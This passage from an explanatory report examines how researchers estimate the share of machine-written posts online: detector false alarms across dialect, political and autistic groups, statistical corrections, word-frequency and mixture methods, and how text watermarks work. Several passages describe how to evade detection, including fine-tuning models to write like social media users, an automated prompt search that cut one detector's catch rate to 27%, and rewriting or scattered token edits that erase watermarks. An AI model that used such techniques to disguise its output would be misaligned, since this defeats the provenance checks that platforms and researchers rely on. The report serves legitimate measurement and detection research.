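Slang and dialect have a larger effect. In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) ran four openly available detectors on many kinds of human writing, including sentences in Generation Z slang paired with formal versions. Desklib, a trained classifier, flagged 88% of the slang sentences and 59% of the formal ones as machine-written. RADAR, another trained classifier, flagged 96% and 70%, and a third flagged 96% and 45%. The fourth detector, which measures how well a text compresses, flagged almost none of either. The rates for formal sentences are high partly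 because each text is only one sentence long. But the two versions have the same meaning, so the gap between them comes mainly from style. The three classifiers also flagged tweets in African American English more often than tweets in standard American English.

A language model can also learn to imitate informal writing. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) of the National Research Council Canada studied this in *When Detection Fails*. They took 11,000 human posts written on X before March 2022 on 11 disputed topics, including abortion, Brexit, climate change, migration and the war in Ukraine. They then generated 505,159 posts on the same topics with four models from OpenAI and Meta, using both the standard models and versions they had fine-tuned to write like social media users.

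The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Humans wrote half of the posts in each test, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Who or what judged the posts | Accuracy, standard model | Accuracy, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| A RoBERTa classifier trained on posts from the same model | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Binoculars, default threshold | 56.9% | 49.9% |
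| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The RoBERTa classifier was trained on output from the same model it was judging, an advantage no outside researcher would have. When Dawkins and colleagues trained it on posts from standard models instead, its accuracy on posts from fine-tuned models was between 50% and 56%. Even 71.6% accuracy is far too low for counting posts. If a classifier with that accuracy mislabeled human and model posts at the same rate, and a language model wrote 50 of 1,000 posts, the classifier would flag 36 of the 50, along with about 270 of the 950 human posts.

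Many of the signs that a standard model wrote a post are superficial. In the study by Dawkins and colleagues, standard models' posts were longer than human ones and had far more emojis, while the fine-tuned models' posts were close to the human average on nearly every feature measured. The 250 human readers, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, did little better than chance on the fine-tuned posts. The experienced readers whom Russell and colleagues tested might have done better.

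Some later results are more encouraging. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) compared human replies on X with replies from language models in English and German. Fine-tuning made the models' replies more similar to human ones, but classifiers could still tell them apart. This is compatible with the Canadian findings, since 71.6% is also well above chance. Both studies suggest that some trace of the model remains, but that a detector may need examples from the same model, or a very similar one, to detect it. Dawkins and colleagues tested only English posts and models from 2024, and did not include Pangram's detector.

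A count of flagged posts misses some kinds of machine-written text more often than others. A councillor who pastes a chatbot's answer into X uses a standard model, whose style detectors can recognize. Someone running a network of coordinated accounts has a reason to fine-tune a model but not to publish it, and the posts may pass as human. The flagged share could be a fair estimate of ordinary chatbot use while leaving out much of the covert campaigning that worries people most.

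### Errors that differ between groups

False alarms would matter less for political comparisons if they fell equally on all sides. Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, checked whether they do, using comments that are older than the technology. A social media comment from before the release of GPT-2 in 2019 is almost certainly human, so any flag on it is a false alarm. Nobody has to label the comments by hand, and the test uses real political arguments instead of essays. (The paper sets the cutoff at 1 January 2019 but labels the comments "2019". The difference hardly matters, as very few people had access to a capable language model that year.)

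They used comments on YouTube videos from CNN, MSNBC and Fox News, and comments in Reddit forums for Democrats and for Republicans. They left out comments of 50 tokens or fewer because the detectors did even worse on those. Besides Binoculars and RADAR, they tested RAIDAR, which has a language model rewrite a text and measures how much changes, on the theory that models make fewer changes to machine text. They also tested Ghostbuster, which feeds probabilities from several simple language models into a classifier. The table shows the share of the old comments that each detector flagged. The paper gives no Binoculars figures for the general YouTube comments.

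| Detector | Reddit, Democrats | Reddit, Republicans | CNN | MSNBC | Fox News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIDAR | 17.9% | 11.2% | 13.9% | 16.9% | 14.8% |
| RADAR | 62.5% | 40.0% | 66.0% | 69.2% | 65.6% |
| Binoculars | 15.2% | 14.6% | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Ghostbuster | 13.3% | 18.1% | 17.3% | 21.4% | 18.6% |

Every number in the table should be close to zero. Dutta and colleagues had tuned RAIDAR and Ghostbuster to a false-positive rate of 1% on the detectors' own test data, but the rate on political comments was 11 to 21 times as high. RADAR flagged most of the comments. In other studies of human-written text, it flagged 1% of Basu and colleagues' news articles, 88% of Park and colleagues' academic documents and 96% of the slang sentences.

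Dutta and colleagues conclude that the detectors flag liberal text "(slightly)" more often than conservative text. On Reddit, RAIDAR and RADAR flagged Democrats' comments about 1.6 times as often as Republicans', Binoculars showed almost no difference, and Ghostbuster flagged Republicans' comments more often. On YouTube, all three detectors flagged comments on MSNBC more often than those on Fox News, by two to four percentage points, but two of the three flagged comments on CNN less often than those on Fox News. The margins of error are mostly between two and four points, so several of these gaps could be due to chance, but the RAIDAR and RADAR gaps on Reddit are too large for that.

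The audit does not show that detectors respond to political opinions themselves. Dutta and colleagues infer people's politics from where they comment, and a conservative can comment on a CNN video. The groups' comments may also differ in length, vocabulary or subject. Subject had a clear effect in the audit. RAIDAR flagged 21% of old comments about LGBTQ+ people on CNN's videos, compared with 14% of CNN comments in general. Basu and colleagues compared news articles that earlier researchers had rated left-leaning or right-leaning, and found gaps of two points or less for all four detectors. Professional journalists probably write more alike than Reddit users do, so their style shows less of their politics.

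Dutta and colleagues labelled the wrongly flagged old comments as human and added them to RAIDAR's training data, much as Emi and Spero did for Pangram. Retraining lowered the false-positive rate from 14.8% to 9.3% on Fox News but only from 16.9% to 15.3% on MSNBC, so the gap between the channels grew from two percentage points to six.

Detectors also make uneven errors outside party politics. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 detector on 59,947 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and the rest from general forums with similar kinds of posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. After the researchers allowed for post length and other differences, the odds of a flag were 25% higher for the autism forums. When they cut every post to exactly 300 words, the odds were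 50% higher.

The gap is only about four or five extra false alarms per 1,000 posts. The evidence is also limited. Chambers and Kelley used a single detector, built for a model that few people still use. They inferred autism from the forum, so each group includes some people who belong in the other. Some posts are from as late as 2024, and a language model may have written a few of them. The same 2019 detector flagged 93% of Park and colleagues' human-written documents, so its error rate evidently depends heavily on the kind of text or on how researchers set it up. Still, an online debate about disability benefits might attract many autistic people on one side, and a detector with this bias would wrongly flag slightly more of that side's posts as machine-written.

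These differences in error can make two parties seem to differ when they don't. Suppose that supporters of two parties each post 1,000 comments, and that language models wrote 50 in each group. A detector catches 40 of each 50, but its false-positive rates are those of RAIDAR on Reddit, 17.9% for the first party and 11.2% for the second. It then flags 170 human comments from the first party and 106 from the second. The flagged shares are 21.0% and 14.6%, so the first party seems to use language models 44% more than the second, although both use them equally. The bias can also hide a real difference, because the flagged shares would be about the same if models wrote 5% of the first party's comments and 14% of the second's.

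Length alone can have the same effect. If one party's supporters write 100-token posts and the other's write 25-token posts, a detector that follows Janga and Zhan's simpler formula and wrongly flags 1% of the first party's human-written posts will wrongly flag 12.2% of the second's.

One remedy might be to subtract each group's 2019 false-alarm rate from its flagged share today. Dutta and colleagues also ran the detectors on comments from 2024, so this can be tried on the two Reddit forums.

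| Detector | Democrats, 2019 to 2024 | Change in points | Republicans, 2019 to 2024 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIDAR | 17.9% to 23.3% | +5.4 | 11.2% to 22.2% | +11.0 |
| RADAR | 62.5% to 72.2% | +9.7 | 40.0% to 40.1% | +0.1 |
| Binoculars | 15.2% to 15.1% | −0.1 | 14.6% to 10.0% | −4.6 |
| Ghostbuster | 13.3% to 15.3% | +1.9 | 18.1% to 17.9% | −0.2 |

According to RAIDAR, machine-written text grew twice as much among Republicans as among Democrats. According to RADAR, it grew only among Democrats. Binoculars flagged fewer Republican comments in 2024 than in 2019, when the true share was practically zero. Part of that drop may be chance, but if any of it is real, the false-positive rate must have changed, perhaps because the commenters or their topics were different.

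## How is a share estimated when the detector makes mistakes?

Subtracting a group's old false-alarm rate from its flagged share, as in the Reddit comparison above, roughly removes the human posts flagged by mistake, but it doesn't account for the machine-written posts that the detector misses. Medical researchers have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is, because a screening test flags some healthy people and misses some sick ones. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate and how to correct it. Researchers now apply this correction to machine-written text.

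### Correcting the flagged share

Let $s$ be the true machine-written share of a sample, $T$ the detector's true-positive rate and $F$ its false-positive rate. The detector flags a fraction $T$ of the machine-written posts and a fraction $F$ of the human ones, so the flagged share $f$ is

$$f=sT+(1-s)F=F+s(T-F)$$

Solving for $s$ gives the corrected share:

$$s=\frac{f-F}{T-F}$$

Suppose a language model wrote 2,000 of 100,000 posts, and a detector has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 1,600 of the machine-written posts and 980 of the 98,000 human ones, a total of 2,580, or 2.58% of all posts. The correction gives (2.58 − 1)/(80 − 1) = 2%, the true share. The correction does not identify which of the flagged posts are human. The same formula, applied with each party's own false-positive rate, also corrects the comparison of two parties in the previous section,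 where the flagged shares of 21.0% and 14.6% both become 5%.

The estimated share depends on the error rates used to calculate it. The table keeps the flagged share at 2.58% and the true-positive rate at 80%, and changes only the assumed false-positive rate.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected share |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 2.0% | 0.7% |
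| 2.5% | 0.1% |

If the true false-positive rate were 1.5 percentage points higher than estimated, the corrected share of machine-written posts would be close to zero. The true-positive rate matters less here. If it were 60% instead of 80%, the corrected share would be 2.7%.

When the flagged share is high, the corrected share depends more on the true-positive rate than on the false-positive rate. If a detector flags 40% of a sample, raising the assumed false-positive rate from 0.1% to 2.5% lowers the corrected share from 49.9% to 48.4%, while lowering the true-positive rate from 95% to 60% raises it from 41% to 66%. A researcher studying long LinkedIn posts therefore needs to know how much machine text the detector misses, while one studying political discussion on Reddit, where the flagged share is around 1%, needs a very precise estimate of the false-positive rate.

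That precision takes a large test. Suppose a detector flags 20 of 2,000 posts known to be written by people. The measured false positive rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.6% and 1.5%, so the corrected share in the example could be between 1.3% and 2.5%. Measuring the rate to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 human posts. With 100,000 posts in the main sample, the chance error in the flagged share is already only a tenth of a point, so collecting more would hardly help.

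*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) carries this uncertainty into the final estimate. The study used the formula to estimate how many of 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, after measuring its classifier's error rates on only 164 pairs. It recomputed the corrected share 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random set of papers and new error rates consistent with the small test. The spread of the results gives the confidence interval. The study redrew whole papers because pairs from the same paper are not independent. A study of posts should redraw whole accounts for the same reason, since a few accounts produce most of the machine-written text.

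If the flagged share is below the false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative estimate, which the same researchers set to zero. This is sensible for a single sample, but it makes the average over many samples too high. If 20 forums contained no machine-written posts, about ten of the estimates would be slightly above zero by chance, and the negative ones that should balance them would be set to zero.

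The formula fails altogether when the detector flags human and machine text at the same rate, because it then flags the same fraction of posts whatever the true share. This can happen even with a respected detector. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* applied Binoculars to English web pages. In labelled test collections, the detector had caught between 36% and 73% of text that a model wrote or helped to write. On the real pages, it was estimated to flag machine and human text at about the same rate, with a difference of between −0.06 and 0.04 depending on the kind of page.

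### Error rates from before ChatGPT

Researchers can measure a detector's false-positive rate on posts from before late 2022, as Dutta and colleagues did with old comments in their audit. For web pages, too, that rate was far higher than in a standard test. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* set an open detector's threshold to flag 1% of the human text in a test collection. On web pages from 2019 to 2021, the detector flagged 4.5% of those in English only and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, so the detector may have reacted to page templates instead of the writing. The researchers used these rates in a statistical model to correct their estimate for the web as a whole.

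The true-positive rate, the fraction of machine-written text that a detector catches, cannot be estimated from old posts because they contain no machine-written text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* took the fraction of machine-written essays that the detectors missed from earlier tests, because it had no record of which recent applicants had used a model.

Most researchers generate machine text themselves and measure how much of it a detector catches. The result depends on which text they test. The open detector in the web study caught 90% of fully generated English text across all the test collections, but 72.5% once the researchers left out the collection that its developers had used for training. Using the 90% figure would have made their estimate of the machine-written share about a fifth too low.

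The true-positive rate can also fall suddenly when a company releases a new model. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) reports that Pangram classified only 34% of texts from OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.4 as AI or AI-assisted, although it had been nearly perfect on older models. If the detector in the example above had a true-positive rate of 34% instead of 80%, the same flagged share of 2.58% would mean that 4.8% of the posts were machine-written. People who want to avoid detection can also lower the true-positive rate. Ren and colleagues used an automated search to find a rewriting prompt that cut Pangram's detection rate on scientific abstracts from 96% to 27%.

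The false-positive rate from old posts can go out of date too, as people write about new subjects and a platform gains users who have no old posts to test. If the flagged share then rises, the cause may be more machine text or a change in either error rate, and researchers can't tell which from the flags alone. In the web study, the researchers let both error rates shift once after 2021 but had to limit the likely size of the shift in advance. They also estimated false alarms separately by length, because the share of pages with 300 words or more had grown from 49% to 54%, and detectors catch more machine text in longer pages.

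Researchers could measure a detector's errors on recent human posts, but any recent public post may be machine-written. Ren and colleagues note that researchers might have to pay people to write and make sure that they use no model. They propose instead to train a classifier on the texts under study, together with a set of texts known to be human. The classifier learns to accept all the known human texts and as few of the unlabelled ones as possible. This works because texts from language models resemble one another, so a large batch reveals patterns that a single text does not. The method caught 93.3% of the abstracts that Ren and colleagues had rewritten to evade detection. If human writing has changed, researchers can use a set of known machine texts instead. Ren and colleagues tested the method on scientific abstracts and a general collection of test texts. It depends on human and machine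 writing remaining different enough to separate.

### Counting words instead of posts

Some researchers estimate the share from word frequencies, without classifying individual posts. Language models use certain words more often than people do, so these words become more common as machine text spreads. The arithmetic is the same as for a detector, because each such word can be treated as a crude detector that flags every post containing it. Its false-positive rate is the fraction of human posts that contain the word, and its true-positive rate is the fraction of machine-written posts that do.

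Suppose a word appeared in 1.0% of posts before ChatGPT and appears in 1.6% now, and that 21% of machine-written posts contain it. The machine-written share is (1.6 − 1.0)/(21 − 1.0) = 0.6/20, or 3%. If 3,000 of 100,000 posts were machine-written, the word would appear in 630 of them and in 970 of the human posts, for a total of 1,600, or 1.6%.

The 21% is hard to find because it depends on which models people use and what they ask for. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) avoided needing such a number by estimating a minimum share. They counted words in 14.4 million abstracts from PubMed, a library of biomedical papers. For each word, they extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict how often it would have appeared in 2024 without language models. The word's excess is its actual frequency minus the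 predicted one. "Potential" appeared in 4.5 percentage points more abstracts than predicted, so a model must have processed at least 4.5% of that year's abstracts. The share would equal the excess only if every abstract that a model processed contained the word and none of them would have contained it otherwise.

Counting abstracts that contain any of a group of words gives a higher minimum share than counting those that contain a single word. Kobak and colleagues found a gap of 11.1 points using 222 rarer words and 11.0 points using ten common words, including "crucial" and "notably". They concluded that language models had processed at least 10% of the 2024 abstracts. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports at least 13.5% from this kind of analysis on more than 15 million abstracts.

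Words also become more common for reasons unrelated to language models. In 2020 and 2021, the words with the largest excess were about Covid, such as "lockdown". Kobak and colleagues therefore sorted 829 excess words by hand into content words and style words, and used only the style words. This step matters even more for political posts, because an election or a war can multiply the use of a word within days, so a sudden rise in a word like "tariff" is weak evidence that language models wrote the posts.

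The minimum can be far below the true share. In the example of the word that rose from 1.0% to 1.6%, the gap is 0.6 points, although the share is 3%. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, narrow the difference. If $q$ is the observed frequency, $p$ the predicted human one, $m$ the unknown frequency in text that a model wrote or edited, and $\beta$ the share of such text, then

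$$\beta=\frac{q-p}{m-p}\ \ge\ \frac{q-p}{1-p}\ \ge\ q-p$$

The middle expression replaces $m$ with its largest possible value, 1. In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with a predicted 33%, so the better minimum is 0.17/0.67, or 25%. Holzwarth and colleagues then tried many groups of marker words and kept the highest minimum. The best group is usually one that nearly every text now contains. Nearly every text that a model wrote or edited must then contain it, so $m$ is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the share. In simulated data, the result was always within two points of the true share.

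By this method, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of a model's help in December 2025. A paper counts if a model edited any passage enough to leave marker words, so these figures mostly measure AI-assisted text. For 2024, Holzwarth and colleagues found 31% for abstracts and 52% for full papers, well above the 12% to 16% in earlier estimates from word gaps alone.

The improved method probably works less well on social media posts. The median abstract has 248 words, enough for several marker words, but a 20-word post may contain none even if a model wrote all of it, so $m$ stays far below 1. For the word in the example, the better minimum is 0.6/99, or 0.61%, which is barely above the simple gap and only a fifth of the true share.

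### Fitting a blend of human and machine text

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimate the frequencies in machine text directly and use many words at once. They studied peer reviews, in which researchers assess papers submitted to conferences. Their human examples were reviews from before ChatGPT. For the machine examples, they gave a language model the papers and the reviewing instructions. They then measured what fraction of human sentences, $p(t)$, and of machine sentences, $q(t)$, contained each adjective $t$. The probability that a human sentence has exactly the adjectives found in sentence $x$ is

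$$P(x)=\prod_{t\in x}p(t)\prod_{t\notin x}\bigl(1-p(t)\bigr)$$

The same formula with $q(t)$ gives $Q(x)$ for machine sentences. It treats adjectives as if they occurred independently, which is not quite true but makes the calculation possible. If a fraction $\alpha$ of sentences is machine-written, the text as a whole is a blend, and the probability of a sentence is $(1-\alpha)P(x)+\alpha Q(x)$. Liang and colleagues choose the $\alpha$ that makes the observed sentences most probable, which means maximising

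$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\bigl((1-\alpha)P(x_i)+\alpha Q(x_i)\bigr)$$

This is called maximum likelihood. Suppose the word from the earlier example appears in 16 of 1,000 posts. If no posts are machine-written, each post has a 1% chance of containing the word. If 3% are, the chance is 1.6%, and if 10% are, it is 3%. Finding the word in 16 posts is about five times as probable at a share of 3% as at zero, and 57 times as probable as at 10%. No other share makes that count more probable, so the estimate is 3%, the same as the simple formula gives. With hundreds of adjectives there is no simple formula, but a computer can find the best $\alpha$ in the same way.

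Liang and colleagues tested the method by mixing human and machine reviews, with machine shares from 0% to 25%. The estimates were within 1.8 points of the true share for the conference they trained on and within 2.4 points for two others. Classifying the sentences one by one and counting the flags gave errors of at least 6.2 and 11.2 points.

After ChatGPT's release, the estimated share of machine-written sentences in real reviews rose from 1.6% to 10.6% at one large machine-learning conference, and from 2.4% to 6.5% at a robotics conference. At a conference on language technology, it was 16.9% after the release. Reviews for the Nature group of journals showed no significant rise. When ChatGPT only corrected typos and grammar, the estimate barely changed. When it expanded a reviewer's outline into full text, the method counted nearly all of the result as machine-written. The estimate therefore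 includes text like the rewritten bus post in the first section, where the person supplied the facts and the model supplied the phrasing.

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to public documents. Its estimate for 687,241 complaints to the US consumer finance regulator rose from 1.5% before ChatGPT to 17.7% in August 2024. For press releases by United Nations country teams, the closest of its sources to political writing, the estimate rose from 3.1% in early 2023 to 13.7% in the third quarter of 2024. Both United Nations figures are probably too high, because in validation tests on older releases the method returned 2.5% when the true share was zero and 13.1% when it was 10%. Correcting for these errors gives about 0.5% and 10.6%.

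The blend is only as good as its two ingredients. Different models and prompts produce different machine examples, and Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two research teams, both using mixture models, estimated 35% and 18% for computer science abstracts from the same few weeks of early 2024. The human examples cause trouble too, as tests on text from before ChatGPT show:

| Test | Text that people wrote | Estimated machine-written share |
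|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Abstracts from 2020, with human examples from 2010 | 15.1% |
| Elazar and Antoniak | Computer science review papers, 2020–2022 | 13.1% |
| Elazar and Antoniak | Other computer science papers, 2020–2022 | 1.9% |
| Wu and Yao | Mathematics and physics papers, 2021 | under 1% |
| Wu and Yao | Economics and management papers, 2021 | 17% |

Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, found that the false signal depended on the writers' country as well as their field. It averaged up to 1% for Russia and 9% for the United States. When they built separate human and machine examples for each combination of country and field, the average false signal stayed at 4% to 5%, but its standard deviation across groups fell from 5.2 percentage points to 1.6. Separate examples for each party or forum might similarly make political comparisons fairer, but a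 result of 4% would still not be evidence of machine text.

Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, combined the two approaches. They used the shares that the mixture method had found in the older papers as its false-positive rates in Rogan and Gladen's formula, separately for review papers and other papers. For 2025, this gave 28.2% for computer science reviews and 18.9% for other papers. Pangram, which had raised no false alarms on the older papers, flagged 43.3% of the reviews and 23.3% of the other papers. Both methods found more machine text in reviews and a steep rise since 2023, but their estimates for reviews differed by 15 points even after the correction.

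### When people pick up the models' words

Every word-based estimate assumes that, without machine text, people would have kept writing much as before, but people also learn words from chatbots. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) looked for this in 737,083 hours of unscripted podcast conversation, where a speaker cannot paste in a model's text. It compared the use of each word with a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT. In the 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was 44% more common than this comparison predicted in science and technology podcasts, but slightly less common than predicted in sports podcasts.

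Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" for "cup". After three minutes of other tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Because each person's synonym was chosen at random, the chatbot must have caused the difference. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate rise in such words in unscripted speech, weaker than the rise in writing, but had no comparison that could prove the cause.

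A change of this size would make the estimate from the example word far too high. If people use the word 44% more often, it appears in 1.44% of human posts instead of 1.0%, and the machine-written share is (1.6 − 1.44)/(21 − 1.44), or 0.8%, instead of 3%. The estimate can also be too low. After the middle of 2024, "delve" fell to 15% below its expected level in the same podcasts, perhaps because people had learned to see it as a sign of ChatGPT. If people avoided the example word to the same degree, the share would be 3.7%.

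The models also change. Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-5 has a much weaker preference for "delve" than earlier models. If the example word appeared in 11% of machine-written posts instead of 21%, the same rise would imply a share of 6%. Changes in the models may partly explain why the estimates for complaints and press releases levelled off in 2024, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. Counting em dashes in posts by members of Congress has the same weakness, since both people and models can change their punctuation.

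These changes matter most for words that have become only a little more common. In the abstracts Kobak and colleagues studied, "delves" was 28 times as frequent in 2024 as the earlier trend predicted. People imitating chatbots might account for a 50% rise, but hardly for one of that size. Holzwarth and colleagues also expect changes in human vocabulary to have a smaller and slower effect than direct editing by models, but they acknowledge that predictions from old data become less reliable every year.

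### Posts that are too short to test

Detectors leave out most short posts, and no correction for error rates can account for them. Suppose only 20% of the posts in a sample are long enough to test, and the corrected share among them is 10%. The long machine-written posts then make up 0.20 × 10% = 2% of the whole sample. The untested 80% could all be human-written or all machine-written, so the overall share is between 2% and 82%. In general, if a fraction $c$ of posts is testable and a share $s$ of those is machine-written, the overall share lies between $cs$ and $cs+(1-c)$.

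Unlike a margin of error, this range does not shrink when a researcher collects more posts of the same kind. La Cava and colleagues tested about 24% of their Reddit comments, and the share among tested comments in r/politics never exceeded 1.28% in any month. If about 24% of r/politics comments were also long enough to test, the data alone would allow an overall share of anywhere from 0.3% to just over 76% in the peak month.

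Researchers can narrow the range only by making an assumption about short posts. If short posts are machine-written no more often than long ones, the range in the first example narrows from 2–82% to 2–10%. Pangram's results for X and Reddit support this assumption, because Pangram flagged a smaller share of posts between 50 and 250 words than of longer ones. But detectors also miss more machine text when posts are short, and the operators of coordinated accounts could well prefer one-line replies. The web study instead excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters and stated that its results do not apply to social platforms.

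Methods based on word frequencies can include short posts, because no single post has to be long enough to classify, but they need a very large sample. Suppose a word appears in 0.2% of short human posts and 3% of short machine-written ones, and that 3% of a million short posts are machine-written. The word then appears in 2,840 posts, compared with 2,000 if people had written them all. A difference of 840 is far too large to be chance. But if people had begun to use the word 42% more often, the count would be the same even if none of the posts were machine-written.

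## Could watermarks and labels give a reliable count?

All the corrections in the previous section depend on differences between human and machine writing, which shift whenever people change their vocabulary or companies release new models. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model's operator adds to its output so that the text can be recognised later. Because the operator designs the pattern, detecting it doesn't require knowing how human and machine writing currently differ. European Union law has required such marks since August 2026, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now adds them to its chatbot's text.

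### Green and red words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) proposed one of the earliest methods. Before the model picks each token, a program combines the operator's secret key with the preceding tokens and uses the result to start a random number generator, which sorts the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. In the simplest version, each list holds half of the vocabulary. Because the sorting depends on the preceding tokens, a word that is green after "cut the" may be red after "save the". The program then raises the scores of the green tokens, and the model picks a token.

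*Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) describes a stricter version in which the model may use only green tokens. This can spoil the text where only one word fits, as when "Minister" is red after "Prime". The softer version adds a fixed bonus to the scores of green tokens. A bonus of 2, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues call moderate, multiplies the odds of a green token by about 7.4. If a green word and a red word would be equally likely without the bonus, the model picks the green one 88% of the time. If a red word would have a probability of 99% without the bonus, the model still picks it 93% of the time.

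To check a text, anyone with the key can rebuild the lists at each position and count the green tokens, without using the language model. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the test score as

$$z=\frac{|s|-\gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

Here $|s|$ is the number of green tokens, $T$ is the number of tokens in the text and $\gamma$ is the green share of the vocabulary. The score is how many standard deviations the green token count is above the number expected by chance.

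Suppose half of the vocabulary is green, and 72% of the tokens in each of two posts are green. One post has 25 tokens, about as many as the post about the 14 bus, and the other has 200.

| Tokens | Green tokens | Expected by chance | z | Human posts with at least as many green tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18 | 12.5 | 5.5/2.5 = 2.2 | about 2% |
| 200 | 144 | 100 | 44/7.07 = 6.2 | about 1 in 5 billion |

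An operator who flagged every post with a score of 2.2 or more would wrongly flag about 2,200 of every 100,000 human posts of 25 tokens. A cutoff of 4 would remove nearly all of these false alarms, but a 25-token post would then need at least 23 green tokens to be flagged. A watermarked model that picks green tokens 72% of the time would reach that number in only 1.5% of its 25-token posts. A 200-token post would need at least 129 green tokens, and 99% of the model's posts of that length would have that many.

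For counting posts, watermark detection has an advantage over the detectors in the earlier sections. Researchers can calculate its false-positive rate, so they don't need old posts to measure it. The rate is also about the same for Democrats, Republicans and people who write in slang, because none of them know the key and they all use green tokens by chance. The main exception is repetition. A repeated phrase has the same colours each time, so the program should count it only once per post.

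The rate of missed posts has no such guarantee. *BiMark* (2025) points out that it depends on how much freedom the model had in choosing its words.

### Google's tournament

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) identifies the mark in Claude's text as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. SynthID-Text changes how the program makes its random choice among the likely words. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) sets out the steps:

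1. The program draws a set of candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities. The same token can come up more than once.
2. It pairs the candidates. A function that depends on the key and the preceding tokens gives each candidate a score, and the higher score wins. The program breaks ties at random.
3. The winners meet in further rounds, each with its own scoring function, until one token is left.

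A program with the key detects the watermark by recomputing the scores for the tokens in a text and combining them. Watermarked text tends to have higher scores.

In a one-round tournament with scores of 0 or 1, suppose that the model gives "overcast" and "grey" a probability of 1/2 each. The two draws differ half of the time, and the winner then has a 3/4 chance of scoring 1. When the draws match, the chance is 1/2. Overall, the chosen word has a 62.5% chance of scoring 1, compared with 50% for human text. If one word had a probability of 99%, the figure would be 50.5%, which leaves almost nothing to detect.

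A single round gives only a weak signal, so SynthID-Text uses 30 by default, according to *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025). The key is as likely to favour "grey" as "overcast" in any given context, so on average the model uses each word as often as it would without the watermark.

According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind served a watermarked model to part of the traffic of its chatbot Gemini and compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those of the unmarked model. The differences were not statistically significant, and raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality. The test is good evidence that the watermark does not bother readers, but it did not measure how often a detector would find the watermark in a social media post.

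A reliable count is unlikely for short text. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), written for companies that mark AI content, gives 200 tokens as the shortest text that current techniques can mark with even "a basic level of reliability". That is more than three times the length of a standard post on X. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that the drafters had discussed this threshold with major providers and that marking lowers the quality only of very short texts.

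An operator could still estimate the share of watermarked posts in a large collection of short posts, even without being able to tell which ones are watermarked. Suppose that a green-list model wrote 3% of a million posts of 25 tokens each, and that 72% of the tokens in its posts are green. The collection would then have about 165,000 more green tokens than the 12.5 million expected by chance, while chance alone would typically shift the total by about 2,500. Common phrases have fixed colours under a given key, which could shift the expected count, so the operator would have to check it on posts from before 2022. The operator would also have to measure the 72% on short political posts, because the rate varies with the kind of text.

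### What the marks miss

Even a perfect detector for one company's watermark could not count the machine-written posts on a platform. One reason is that a watermark depends on choices between words, and some posts allow few. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica", so the watermark cannot affect it. Posts about polling hours, roll-call votes or a candidate's full title also leave little choice of words.

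Rewriting also removes the signal. In a green-list scheme where each list depends on the previous token, replacing one token makes it random whether that token and the next one are green. If a person replaces 50 scattered tokens in the 200-token post above, the expected number of green tokens falls from 144 to 122 and the score from 6.2 to 3.1. If the lists depend on the previous four tokens, replacing every fifth token destroys the whole pattern. Edits that are close together do less damage than scattered ones. Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, which a second model without a watermark can do in seconds.

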